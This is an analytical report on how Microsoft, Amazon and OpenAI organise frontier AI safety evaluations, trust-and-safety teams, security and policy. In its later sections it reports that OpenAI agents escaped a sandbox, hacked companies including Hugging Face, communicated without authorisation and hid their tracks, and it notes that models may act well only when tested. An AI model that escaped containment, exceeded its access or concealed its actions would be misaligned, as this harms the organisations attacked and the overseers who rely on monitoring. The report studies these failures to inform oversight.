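Microsoft did much more for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a small model for finding and fixing software flaws, which it released to selected customers in July 2026. Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a four-part assessment led by the AI Red Team:

- The team measured skills such as writing malware and developing complete exploits, on a network cut off from the internet.
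- An automated system drew on more than a million multi-turn conversations to try to break the safeguards.
- Microsoft's security experts worked with the model by hand, to see whether several harmless-looking answers could add up to an attack.
- An outside firm or group, which the card doesn't name, did its own assessment and found no problems of critical severity.

The company's security experience clearly helped here. The card also includes some poor scores, which make it more credible. For example, the model scored zero in all three categories of ExploitGym, a test of writing working exploits.

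The testers ran these benchmarks on the version with safety training, so a score of zero could mean that the model refused the task or that it couldn't do it. The card gives no results for the malware and exploit tests in the Red Team's assessment, and no rating on the framework's four-level scale. "No critical-severity findings" also does not rule out serious findings one level below.

The contrast with MAI-Thinking-1 suggests that Microsoft tests a dangerous capability most thoroughly when the product is designed to have it. That approach is sensible for a cyber tool, but it could miss an unintended dangerous skill in a general model. Catching such skills is the main reason to have a frontier safety framework.

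### Nova Premier's tests at Amazon

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in February 2025 for the Paris AI summit, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber operations and AI that automates dangerous research. Each has a single critical threshold. A model crosses the weapons threshold if its instruction would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon, and if it offers materially more help than public tools and research do. Amazon then has to add safeguards or pause deployment.

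The first published test under these rules covered Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) concluded that it was safe to release. They work for Amazon Nova Responsible AI, a team whose name suggests it sits close to the model's developers. Their account starts with the finished model, so it doesn't show who handled safety during training.

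Amazon used an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, to test Nova Premier on biological weapons. The firm asked the model 120 questions, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts graded each answer. The model answered 78 questions directly, including 44 that experts thought it should definitely not answer. Those 44 were 61% of all the questions experts put in that group. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

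From what it called a limited, exploratory analysis, Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold. Amazon's summary, that external reviewers agreed the model was safe for release, is much more reassuring. Both statements can be true because the threshold is high, but someone who read only the summary wouldn't learn that the model answered most of the questions it should have refused. Amazon deserves credit for publishing that figure.

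Amazon's internal cybersecurity teams ran the hands-on cyber tests. They tried to get the model to write malware that would escape detection, and asked it to find flaws in old versions of open-source software. They decided that the model met the requirements, largely because it refused or its filters blocked it. This is the clearest case at Amazon of shared corporate staff doing frontier safety work.

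Those results are good for a safeguard, but they are weak evidence of what the model can do. Krishna and colleagues suggest that Nova Premier failed to finish some hacking challenges probably because of caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

METR raised a similar problem with the tests for automated research. It looked for signs of sabotage or deception in simulated research projects and saw none, but Amazon's filters had been running during the simulations, so METR recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards off. It still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, and that better prompting or modest fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. METR had also regraded the model's work on six research-engineering tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or fell well short of a reference solution. A model that does this poorly is a long way from replacing a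 research staff, so this conclusion is much firmer than the one about biology.

### What changed with Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon's next report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), describes a more ambitious evaluation. A Nemesys study with nearly 800 participants tested whether people planned attacks better with the model's help. This measures the risk more directly than grading the model's answers, because an accurate answer may be useless to somebody who can't act on it.

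Nemesys put the model below the overall CBRN threshold but found a meaningful improvement in planning radiological attacks. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring for that subject. The outside evaluation led to a change in the product, which is the purpose of a framework. The example would be stronger if Amazon had published the size of the improvement or said whether anyone repeated the study after the change.

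Microsoft might have classified the same finding differently. On its scale, a model is high-risk if it gives someone with a general scientific education meaningful help to develop and deliver a known CBRN threat. Nova 2.0 Lite might have reached that level for radiological weapons, depending on who the participants were and how much planning counts as development. If it had, Microsoft would have had to add protections and test again. Amazon has only one threshold, which is higher, so it added protections by choice.

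Amazon also gave too little attention to its models' scores on a hard test of laboratory troubleshooting. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% and Nova Premier 30%, while expert virologists average 22.1%, even with the internet. Given these scores, a lack of expert knowledge is no longer a good reason to think the models are safe. But answering questions about experiments is much easier than doing them, so the scores don't mean that either model could turn a novice into a virologist.

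Amazon regards the results as a guide to its agent product, Nova Act, because Nova Act runs on a custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite. Amazon also promised to report on later Nova models as they become generally available.

### Who decides on release

| Step | MAI-Thinking-1 | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Microsoft AI | Not described |
| First safety tests | Microsoft AI's red teamers | Amazon Nova Responsible AI |
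| Tests by other company staff | AI Red Team | Internal cybersecurity teams |
| Outside testers | Unnamed vendors | Nemesys Insights and METR |
| Severe-risk evaluation | Outside the release's scope | CBRN weapons, cyber operations and automated research |
| Release decision | Central review; executives if the frontier framework applies | Senior leadership |

Under Microsoft's framework, the executive officers responsible for AI governance make the final decision. They receive a recommendation, which must show that the risk is medium or lower and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Experts independent of the model team decide whether to involve outside evaluators. On paper, the developers can't approve their own frontier model, but the officers can delegate the decision, and the framework doesn't limit whom they may choose. Microsoft says even less about models outside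 the framework. Central teams verify that developers have dealt with the risks, but it isn't clear who decides if the two disagree.

Neither Nova report names the person who approved the release. Amazon's framework, as published in 2025, has senior leadership decide whether to release a model. Results above a threshold go to the senior vice president over the model team, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. The senior vice president leads the model's developers, but the security officer and the lawyers don't depend on the model's success.

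So the central safety staff at Microsoft and Amazon don't decide whether to release these models. They apparently advise the executives who do, as at Google. There is no public record of either company delaying one of these models because of a severe-risk test, though a delay could easily have happened in private.

### The team closures of 2023

Microsoft's central reviewers have reason to care about their position in the company. The Ethics and Society team had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 cut it to about seven, and Microsoft dismissed them the following March, according to the newsletter Platformer. Platformer also obtained a recording in which an executive told the team that Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Scott now leads the council that oversees responsible AI.

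Microsoft replied that it had been adding responsible AI staff in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. Its later headcounts support this, since full-time posts grew by more than half that year. Microsoft therefore wasn't retreating from responsible AI as a whole when it closed a group that advised designers and kept the office that ran a required review. One case can't prove much, but this one suggests that a safety team is more secure when products can't launch without its review.

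The evidence about Amazon is more limited. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that Twitch, Amazon's video-streaming site, had cut its ethical AI team and made each product team responsible for bias in its own work. The report relied on one former employee, and Twitch declined to comment. Even if the account is right, it is weak evidence about Nova, which Amazon launched more than a year and a half later in a different part of the company. It does show the risk of spreading safety work across product teams, which may not have time for it.

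The clearest changes since then are expansions. In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI started a programme to examine new capabilities, such as agents that operate a computer, before Microsoft has formal rules for them. Microsoft has also recruited 18 universities to help with red teaming. At Amazon, the Nova Premier report has seven authors, five of whom also worked on the Nova 2.0 Lite report, so the core of that team stayed together for at least one more model. Both companies have announced large layoffs since the start of 2025, and neither appears to have said how many of the affected employees worked on responsible AI.

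## Whether trust-and-safety experience carries over to frontier model risks

Google, Microsoft and Amazon employ far more people to fight abuse, fraud and harmful content than they are known to employ on severe AI risks. How much these people's experience helps make a frontier model safer depends on the risk. It applies almost directly when people use a chatbot for child abuse or fraud, and to much of the misuse by groups linked to governments. It helps less with biological weapons, where reviewers need scientific knowledge, and least with a model that acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI has some of this experience too, because it has hired several senior people who learned the work at Meta and Google.

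### The trust-and-safety cycle

Trust-and-safety teams do much of their work in a repeating cycle. Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a study by the British communications regulator, describes most of it, and TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the field's professional association, covers the measurements. For a video that promotes a fake investment, the cycle might go like this:

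1. Policy staff write a rule against investment scams, with detailed guidelines for moderators.
2. Software compares the upload with a database of known violations. If the video is new, a classifier or a viewer's report may flag it later.
3. A moderator reviews the flagged video. Algorithms usually move the most harmful or most popular items up the queue.
4. The company removes the video and may suspend the account.
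5. The uploader appeals, and somebody looks at the case again.
6. Staff recheck some decisions to see how often moderators were wrong, and review a random sample of all videos to estimate how many scams remain.

Ofcom notes that companies design content moderation to limit how many people see harmful content, and that it doesn't guarantee nobody will. Missing a few scams is tolerable, but missing a request for help with a weapon might not be.

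With chatbots, the cycle also loses one of its best sources of information, user reports. Thousands of viewers can report a scam video, but often the only person who sees a chatbot's harmful answer is the person who wanted it. The company therefore has to rely much more on automatic filters, which have to work before the user reads the answer.

Most trust-and-safety professionals do jobs other than moderation, according to *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026), a study based on interviews with 47 of them. Some investigate fraud, process requests from the police or build software that enforces the rules, as TSPA points out. Experience in these jobs probably carries over to frontier model risks better than experience reviewing videos.

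Nobody appears to have tested directly how well each step transfers to frontier models, so the entries below are judgements:

| Step | Child abuse and fraud | State-linked misuse | Biological weapons | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Carries over | Carries over | Needs scientists | Needs alignment researchers |
| Detection | Mostly carries over | Works best on careless groups | Too many false alarms for human review | Has to cover the model's own actions |
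| Review | Carries over | Needs intelligence and cyber analysts | Needs scientists | Needs alignment researchers and security engineers |
| Enforcement | Carries over | Slows groups down | Often too late | No guilty customer to ban |
| Appeals | Carries over | Explanations may help attackers | Useful for scientists blocked by mistake | Doesn't apply |
| Measuring errors | Harder when victims are elsewhere | Skilled groups may go uncounted | Depends on invented test cases | Depends on tests the model may recognise |

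### Child abuse and fraud through a chatbot

A large platform's child-safety team already has definitions of grooming and exploitation, procedures for contacting the police, and reviewers who know how to handle the material. Microsoft has specialised teams for such severe harms, according to its *Reviewer training*. A chatbot company needs all of this and some new rules, for example on whether a chatbot may play a romantic partner for someone who seems to be 15, but writing those rules takes the same kind of judgement that child-safety teams already use.

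Detection carries over less well. Platforms find known images by comparing their hashes (digital fingerprints) with a shared database, but a newly generated image isn't in it. Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023) reported this worry about terrorist material, and it applies equally to images of child abuse. Classifiers can recognise new material, but they make more mistakes than exact matching does.

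Fraud investigators should find chatbot work familiar. Suppose a scammer asks a chatbot for 200 love letters to 200 different people. Each letter looks harmless, so an investigator has to notice how many there are, and perhaps that the account shares a payment card with a banned account. But the victims receive the letters by email or on a dating site, and complain to the email provider or the dating site. The chatbot's developer may never learn that its filters missed the scam, so it will tend to underestimate its error rate.

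### State-linked hacking and influence campaigns

Ben Nimmo's career is the best evidence that threat intelligence experience carries over. He led global threat intelligence at Meta before joining OpenAI in February 2024, and by October OpenAI had uncovered 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, according to a profile in the Sun Journal. In one, an Iranian tried to improve malware for Android phones, and in another, a Russian firm generated fake news articles.

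His method of finding networks by noticing strange text also carried over. Years earlier he had spotted a pro-China network because its fake profiles contained passages from *Dracula*. At OpenAI he found a different network because its members kept posting ChatGPT's refusals by mistake, and he named it "Bad Grammar".

These cases are weaker evidence about skilled groups, which are less likely to post a chatbot's refusal. Katrina Mulligan, who leads national security policy at OpenAI, argued that investigators have to practise on clumsy opponents before they can catch sophisticated ones. That is plausible, but the number of operations OpenAI caught doesn't show how many it missed. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, pointed out that Nimmo's employer gives him a reason to play down the impact of what he finds.

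Bans may hurt abusive users less on a chatbot than on a social network. A propaganda group that Facebook bans loses the followers it spent months collecting. If OpenAI bans the same group, the group keeps its followers and can open another account or switch to a model it can download and run itself.

Hacking requires more technical knowledge than influence campaigns do. In its job advertisement for a *Cyber Operations Lead, Critical Harm Operations*, OpenAI seeks someone with senior experience in cybersecurity and intelligence who can also manage an enforcement operation. The team turns policy into standards for reviewers, quality checks and procedures for escalating urgent cases. OpenAI has therefore kept the trust-and-safety process for its most severe misuse risks and wants an expert to run the cyber work.

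Slow review is harder to fix by hiring. Ofcom found that flagged content typically waits for a moderator because the volume is large and uneven. An AI agent, which can carry out a long task by itself, might finish breaking into a network during that wait. So the developer has to let software interrupt the agent, even though the software will sometimes stop legitimate security tests.

### Help with biological weapons

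A rule against helping people make biological weapons is easy to write, but it is much harder to decide which questions about growing viruses break it. A moderator can recognise a violent video in seconds, but only someone with the right training can tell whether laboratory instructions include the step that amateurs usually get wrong.

Few people in trust and safety seem to have that training. Of the 47 people Shulruff and Menking interviewed, 27 mentioned what they had studied, mostly political science, social work or psychology, computer science and law. None mentioned biology or chemistry. The sample is small and came from events and personal referrals, so it may have missed a few specialists. The last interviews took place in July 2024, and companies may have hired some since.

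The labs are looking for people who know both trust-and-safety work and the specific dangers of frontier models. Anthropic advertised for a "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High-Yield Explosives", and OpenAI had a similar opening, according to Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026). "Policy manager" is a common trust-and-safety title, but very few policy managers at a video site would qualify for this job.

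Frontier model developers also have few past cases to learn from. A spam filter gets millions of new examples a day, while developers know of hardly any people who have seriously tried to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. So experts have to invent examples, and a real attacker may ask for something they didn't think of.

Enforcement also tends to come too late with AI models. A social network can stop more people from seeing a video by removing it, but banning an AI model's user doesn't erase instructions they have copied. Testing before release therefore matters more for AI models. *TrustCon Explores Trust and Safety in the Age of AI* (Magid, 2026) reports that David Orr, Anthropic's head of Safeguards, said at a July 2026 conference that the company prefers to deal with risks before releasing a model because retraining it later takes so much time and computing.

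### How rare requests produce false alarms

Dangerous requests are much harder to detect because they are rare, even with a good classifier. Consider an example with invented numbers, in which a classifier catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. A company runs it on 100 million messages a day, first to find spam and then to find people seeking serious help with a biological weapon.

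| | Spam | Weapons requests |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| Violations a day | 10 million | 10 |
| Caught | 9.5 million | 9.5 |
| Missed | 500,000 | 0.5 |
| False alarms | 900,000 | About 1 million |
| Share of alarms that are real | 91% | About 1 in 105,000 |

The classifier is usable for spam, but for weapons, reviewers would have to check 105,000 alarms to find one real case. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing every alarm would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts, about as many as Google planned to have working on harmful content in 2018. The reviewers would also need to understand biology.

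If half the alarms were to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 10.5 million:

0.95 × (1 / 10,000,000) ≈ 0.000000095

That is roughly 100,000 times better than its actual rate of 1%. A second, more accurate classifier could filter the flagged messages. If it kept 95% of the real cases and wrongly kept 0.1% of the others, about 1,000 false alarms would remain. About 63 specialists could review these at half an hour each. But the two classifiers together would miss about one real case a day, twice as many as before. The calculation also assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, but both would probably flag a virology student's homework by mistake.

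A classifier that raises a million false alarms a day can be accurate enough for refusing requests but far too inaccurate for banning accounts. Suppose one missed request in 100,000 leads to an attack that causes $10 billion of damage. Each miss then costs $100,000 on average, so catching 9.5 requests a day prevents $950,000 of expected damage. If a mistaken refusal costs a user 10 cents in wasted time, refusing every flagged request costs $100,000 a day, which is clearly worthwhile even though nearly every refusal is wrong. If each alarm came from a different account and a mistaken ban cost $20, banning all of them would cost $20 million.

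Trust-and-safety teams already make this kind of trade-off. TSPA advises that when someone is in imminent danger, it may be worth accepting several false alarms for each missed case. In the weapons example there are two million false alarms. The refusals would also mostly affect people with legitimate questions about biology. If biology made up 1% of all messages, the classifier could block almost every biology question without exceeding its 1% error rate. Appeals, or a way for scientists to prove who they are, would matter much more than the average cost of 10 cents suggests.

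Random sampling also becomes impractical when dangerous requests are very rare. If staff read 30 million random messages and found no dangerous request, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one message in 10 million was dangerous. At five minutes a message, this would take about 1,250 people a full year. TSPA warns that rarer violations need larger samples, but few platforms have to measure anything this rare.

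Developers can test the system with invented requests and count how many it misses. Managers at platforms similarly test moderators by sending them selected older cases. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* warns that this can give misleading results if the older cases don't resemble new ones. The problem is worse for biological weapons, because even the original cases are mostly guesses.

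### A model that acts against its developers' intentions

The trust-and-safety cycle depends on a person breaking a rule and the company being able to act against that person. When a model misbehaves by itself, the customer may have asked for something harmless. Banning the customer wouldn't change the model, so the developer has to retrain it, restrict what it can do or shut it down. Errors are also harder to measure, since a model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested.

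OpenAI faced such a case in the summer of 2026. Its agents hacked into companies, including the software company Hugging Face, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Two people from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since dismissed them, for reasons they dispute. OpenAI also let the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research examine internal records.

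The choice of investigators suggests that OpenAI wanted people who study why models behave as they do. OpenAI has also been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations they affected, much as a security team does after an ordinary break-in. Experience at a large company would help with that work, though the relevant experience would come more from security than from content moderation.

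Policy writers might also help, since developers train models on written principles and people who have written rules for thousands of moderators know how differently readers can interpret one sentence. But while a moderator can ask what a rule means, a model may learn to satisfy the wording in a way nobody expected.

### The practitioners' arguments

Del Harvey, who built Twitter's trust-and-safety organisation and now chairs TSPA, argues that AI safety is the next stage of trust and safety. According to Magid, Harvey thinks teams that developed policies and systems against spam and abuse already have the skills that generative AI requires. Harvey is largely right about misuse. Orr described a similar approach at Anthropic, which tries to anticipate different kinds of users, from sophisticated criminals to well-meaning people who misuse a model by accident. But this approach only considers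 human users, so it doesn't cover the risk that a model has harmful aims of its own.

The World Economic Forum (2024) argues more narrowly that trust-and-safety professionals' experience of assessing risks can improve AI evaluations. They should be good at identifying who might abuse a product and who would be harmed, but testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon is more like running a laboratory experiment.

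Trust-and-safety teams can also offer experience in crisis response. The Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies after the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand, produced a protocol that helped companies remove footage of a 2022 shooting in Buffalo. OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Call in November 2023. The habit of warning competitors quickly could help AI companies if a group was refused by one chatbot and then tried another. But Jacinda Ardern, who co-founded the Call, told Axios that companies had often failed to use their protocols properly during the Israel–Hamas conflict, and linked the problem to budget and job cuts at large technology companies.

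Practitioners disagree about how ready existing teams are. A product director at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, said in 2025 that the job was no longer just about moderating what users post. The company says that teams that once removed content now attack language models to find weaknesses and adjust their filters. ActiveFence, which sells safety tools, describes a moderation team that had to advise on its company's models without knowing the basic concepts, and ended up buying services it didn't fully understand. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) argues that frameworks built for content have no established method for AI harms that spread from one product to another. All three companies sell help with these problems, so they have a reason to say that the job is changing and that clients need support.

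Academic research hasn't settled the matter. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) studies a related question, how generative AI affects trust and safety. Shulruff and Menking conclude that their interviewees' expertise rests on curiosity, collaboration, reflection and seeking other perspectives. These qualities would help in nearly any difficult job, so the finding is only weak evidence about whether that expertise carries over to frontier models in particular.

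Researchers could test directly, and fairly cheaply, whether trust-and-safety experience carries over. They could plant a few dangerous requests in a set of chatbot conversations, then have experienced platform investigators and newcomers with the same scientific training review the set. If the investigators found more of the requests without raising more false alarms, their experience would be worth paying for.

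### Moves from large platforms to the labs

Labs can hire people with much of this experience. Dave Willner led trust-and-safety teams at Facebook and Airbnb before running OpenAI's for a year and a half, according to The Decoder's *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI’s trust and safety head steps down*. Nimmo joined OpenAI from Meta in 2024. Allison Fine Mishkin, who leads youth policy at OpenAI, previously led product policy for children and families at Google, according to FOSI's *Dr. Allison Fine Mishkin*.

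Two others joined OpenAI by way of other companies. John Buckley worked on child safety at Facebook, YouTube and Google, then at LEGO, before OpenAI hired him to lead its child-safety policy. Brian Fishman ran counterterrorism policy at Facebook and co-founded Cinder, a trust-and-safety software company, before he joined OpenAI to work on violence and political manipulation. People Matters' *OpenAI's latest leadership hire isn't an engineer* reported both appointments. A large company's former staff can therefore help a lab years after they leave.

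OpenAI has also brought in security experience by hiring Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, for the same position, according to heise online's *From Palantir to OpenAI*.

OpenAI hired platform veterans for the risks closest to their old jobs, but for severe risks it chose people with backgrounds in AI products and development. Dylan Scandinaro, who became head of preparedness in February 2026, came from Anthropic's technical staff and had earlier worked on artificial training data for Gemini at Google DeepMind, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. Irina Kofman managed generative AI products at Meta before joining OpenAI in 2024 with an initial focus on preparedness and safety, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Taps Ex-Meta Exec to Lead Strategic Initiatives* reported. Eight publicised appointments are a small sample, and they leave out the ordinary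 investigators and reviewers who do most of the work.

There is less evidence about Anthropic. Its security chief came from Netflix, but moves from large platforms into its safeguards team are harder to document.

In autumn 2024, Nimmo was one of only a handful of full-time threat investigators at OpenAI, while Meta and other large companies had far bigger teams. He argued that AI tools let a few investigators do much more work. The tools probably do help them sort through more suspicious accounts, but the groups he investigates can also use AI to create more accounts.

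The supply of experienced people is also limited. When Twitter and Meta cut staff in 2022, other companies rushed to recruit the departing workers, and one founder called the talent pool small in The Seattle Times' *Sympathy, and job offers, for Twitter’s misinformation experts*. Newcomers can learn the basics from TSPA's *Trust & Safety Curriculum*, which volunteers wrote partly to help start-ups build teams.

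### What the large companies keep

An investigator who leaves Google for OpenAI or Anthropic can still use her methods but loses access to Google's records. Those records could show, for example, that the phone number used to open a new Gemini account had also been used to open 300 spam accounts on YouTube. If the same number were used to sign up with her new employer, she would see only a new customer. Google doesn't appear to have said how often it makes such connections, and privacy rules or internal restrictions may prevent some of them.

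Large companies also have tools adapted to their own products over many years. A lab can buy some substitutes from companies such as Cinder and ActiveFence, but it still has to connect them to its systems and train people to use them. A large review staff is harder to acquire. A company that already has reviewers working around the clock in dozens of languages can quickly reassign some of them to chatbot abuse, while a lab might take months to hire its first reviewer who speaks Burmese.

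These advantages matter most for fraud, child safety and influence campaigns, where abuse is common and new cases resemble old ones. They matter much less for biological weapons, because even a huge archive of scam videos is almost no help in identifying dangerous laboratory questions. The labs also have records of people trying to misuse frontier models, which most social networks lack. Google has both kinds of record, which could give it an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic if the people who protect Gemini are allowed to combine them.

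## How OpenAI built its safeguards, security and policy teams

OpenAI was a research lab of roughly 120 people with very little trust-and-safety experience when it opened its first commercial interface in June 2020. The interface let outside developers build products on its text model, GPT-3. OpenAI began with a private test and a waiting list. Its staff reviewed each product before the public could use it, and the company said it would cut off developers whose products served purposes such as harassment or spam.

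Reviewing each customer individually only works when there are few of them. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021 and released ChatGPT a year later, and a million people signed up within five days. Spending an hour on each of them would have taken 500 reviewers a year. OpenAI had to build most of its enforcement and security departments while the customers were arriving.

### Safeguards

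Dave Willner left OpenAI in July 2023 after leading trust and safety for a year and a half, so he must have started around early 2022, when the company had been selling access to its models for about 18 months. OpenAI looked for a successor and gave up, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a news item based on reporting by The Information. That December it divided the work among three teams instead. Safety Systems handled the safe release of current models, Superalignment worked on controlling future models smarter than people, and Preparedness tested models for dangerous capabilities.

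OpenAI divided its safety work largely by how capable the model was, which suited a company whose worst risks came from models it hadn't built yet. A social network usually divides this work by type of abuse, with one team for fraud and another for terrorism. Superalignment and Preparedness were both less than six months old and neither did ordinary enforcement, so most of Willner's work presumably went to Safety Systems.

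OpenAI was also late to publish threat reports. It released its first account of state-linked hackers using its models in February 2024, 14 months after ChatGPT's release, following an investigation with Microsoft's threat-intelligence staff. Ben Nimmo joined OpenAI from Meta the same month.

By late 2026, OpenAI's safeguards had several layers. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published before releasing GPT-6 Astra, lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers that check conversations, and investigators who look for abuse afterwards. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky face stricter limits, and a round-the-clock team responds to newly discovered ways of tricking the model. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers who try many times could still get past the refusals, but they would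 also have to get past the classifiers.

### Security

OpenAI had a head of security, Matt Knight, before it hired Dane Stuckey as chief information security officer in October 2024. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum early in 2023 and copied details about the company's technology, but did not reach the systems that held its models. OpenAI told its staff about the break-in but not the public. In June 2024 it added Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, to its board.

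OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as Microsoft's framework, gives the most complete description of the company's security programme. It also sets out how OpenAI meets Californian and European law. OpenAI encrypts its model weights, requires several people to approve access to them, screens employees, and hires outsiders to attack its systems. OpenAI's framework contains no staff numbers.

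One of the framework's entries on insider threats, published in May 2026, is that OpenAI runs models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) with restricted outside connections by default. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. The entry may have been accurate, since a default can have exceptions, but the attack shows that a list of controls is little evidence that they will hold. The framework also applied mainly to models that OpenAI had released to customers, and the attack came from agents in an internal test.

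According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company has since isolated risky research more strictly from the internet, removed vulnerable shared services, and begun using its own models to continually attack the barriers. It expects models to do most of its security work before long. If it's right, the number of security engineers will become a weaker measure of how well it protects its models.

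### Policy

OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, left at the end of 2020 to help found Anthropic. The policy function stayed very small until ChatGPT made the company famous. The global affairs team, which talks to governments, had three people at the start of 2023 and 35 by June 2024, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to have 50 by the end of the year. This is one of the few public headcounts for any of OpenAI's safety-related functions.

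Chris Lehane now runs policy as chief global affairs officer. In September 2026, he promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) to work with Congress on mandatory safety rules that depend on what a model can do. He wrote that OpenAI will support state laws until Congress acts. OpenAI's policy newsletter called for amending California's SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training, which OpenAI itself had only just begun to do thoroughly.

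Two years earlier, the same part of OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill. OpenAI could defend both positions because it argued in 2024 that such rules should be national.

Some policy staff work on issues more directly related to the models. Sasha Baker, the head of national security policy, signed OpenAI's plan for giving trusted defenders access to its hacking tools. Deciding who counts as trusted is both safeguards and policy work, since the same tools would be useful to attackers.

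### The teams that did not last

OpenAI has repeatedly created a team for severe or long-term risks and then broken it up:

| Team | Created | Closed or split | Where its work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Before October 2024 | October 2024 | Economic research to the chief economist; the rest not specified |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | February 2026 | Various teams |
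| Preparedness | October 2023 | July 2026, disputed by OpenAI | Separate leads for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks |

Superalignment matters most because OpenAI promised it resources. The company pledged to give the team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn, citing about half a dozen people familiar with it, reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to that and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (The Verge, *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*).

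Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have given the team less than it seemed to, because the team's share would have shrunk as OpenAI's total computing grew. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing a year by July 2023, and its total then tripled every year. The team's 20 units would be 20% of the total in the first year, 6.7% in the second, 2.2% in the third and 0.7% in the fourth. It was also unclear whether the team would get its computing evenly over the period or mostly at the end, so OpenAI could have said for years that it was on schedule. But the refused requests suggest that the team was short of chips at the time, however one reads the pledge.

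Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, reducing their number from about 30 to 16, according to Fortune (2024). Miles Brundage, who ran AGI Readiness, left in October. He did not specify where most of his staff would go.

Mission Alignment was much smaller, with six or seven people. Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that OpenAI confirmed it had given them other jobs and called the change routine. According to Gizmodo, the team's leader, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist and resigned in July, a few days before news broke that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving.

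The head of preparedness post has been just as unstable. Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, held it from October 2023 until OpenAI moved him to other research in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela then held it for about eight months before becoming an intern on a healthcare team because he wanted to write code again. Nobody held the title for roughly ten months, until Dylan Scandinaro took it in February 2026. By August he was concentrating on AI that improves itself.

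The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, but said its specialists in cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that this is much the same arrangement the newspaper had reported. Apparently nobody lost a job, and OpenAI may well have kept all the expertise. But the person who had overseen all these risks now concentrates on one of them, and Jain oversees the rest along with everything else in safety.

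### Whether the work continued elsewhere

OpenAI usually replies that it spreads safety work through the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* says that researchers who work beside the engineers can object earlier, but that a separate team is freer to push back. Much the same arguments apply to Google's evaluators.

OpenAI has moved a long way towards combining safety with research. In July 2026 Mark Chen, its chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. A month later Google announced the opposite change, saying it would move its responsibility team out of the division that builds its models, so the two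 companies were probably trying to fix different problems.

Some evidence suggests that the work continues when a post is empty. OpenAI had no head of preparedness in July 2025, when it first treated a model as having "High" biological capability and added the protections its rules require. It also published a new version of those rules while the post was empty. Heidecke's team did preparedness evaluations too.

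The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence against OpenAI's reported decision to split up Preparedness than it looks, because the attack began on 11 July, before the split. OpenAI didn't learn of the attack until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026), partly because its monitoring didn't cover every test in which models used tools. One would expect such gaps when no single team is responsible for the whole process, but this one existed under the old structure too.

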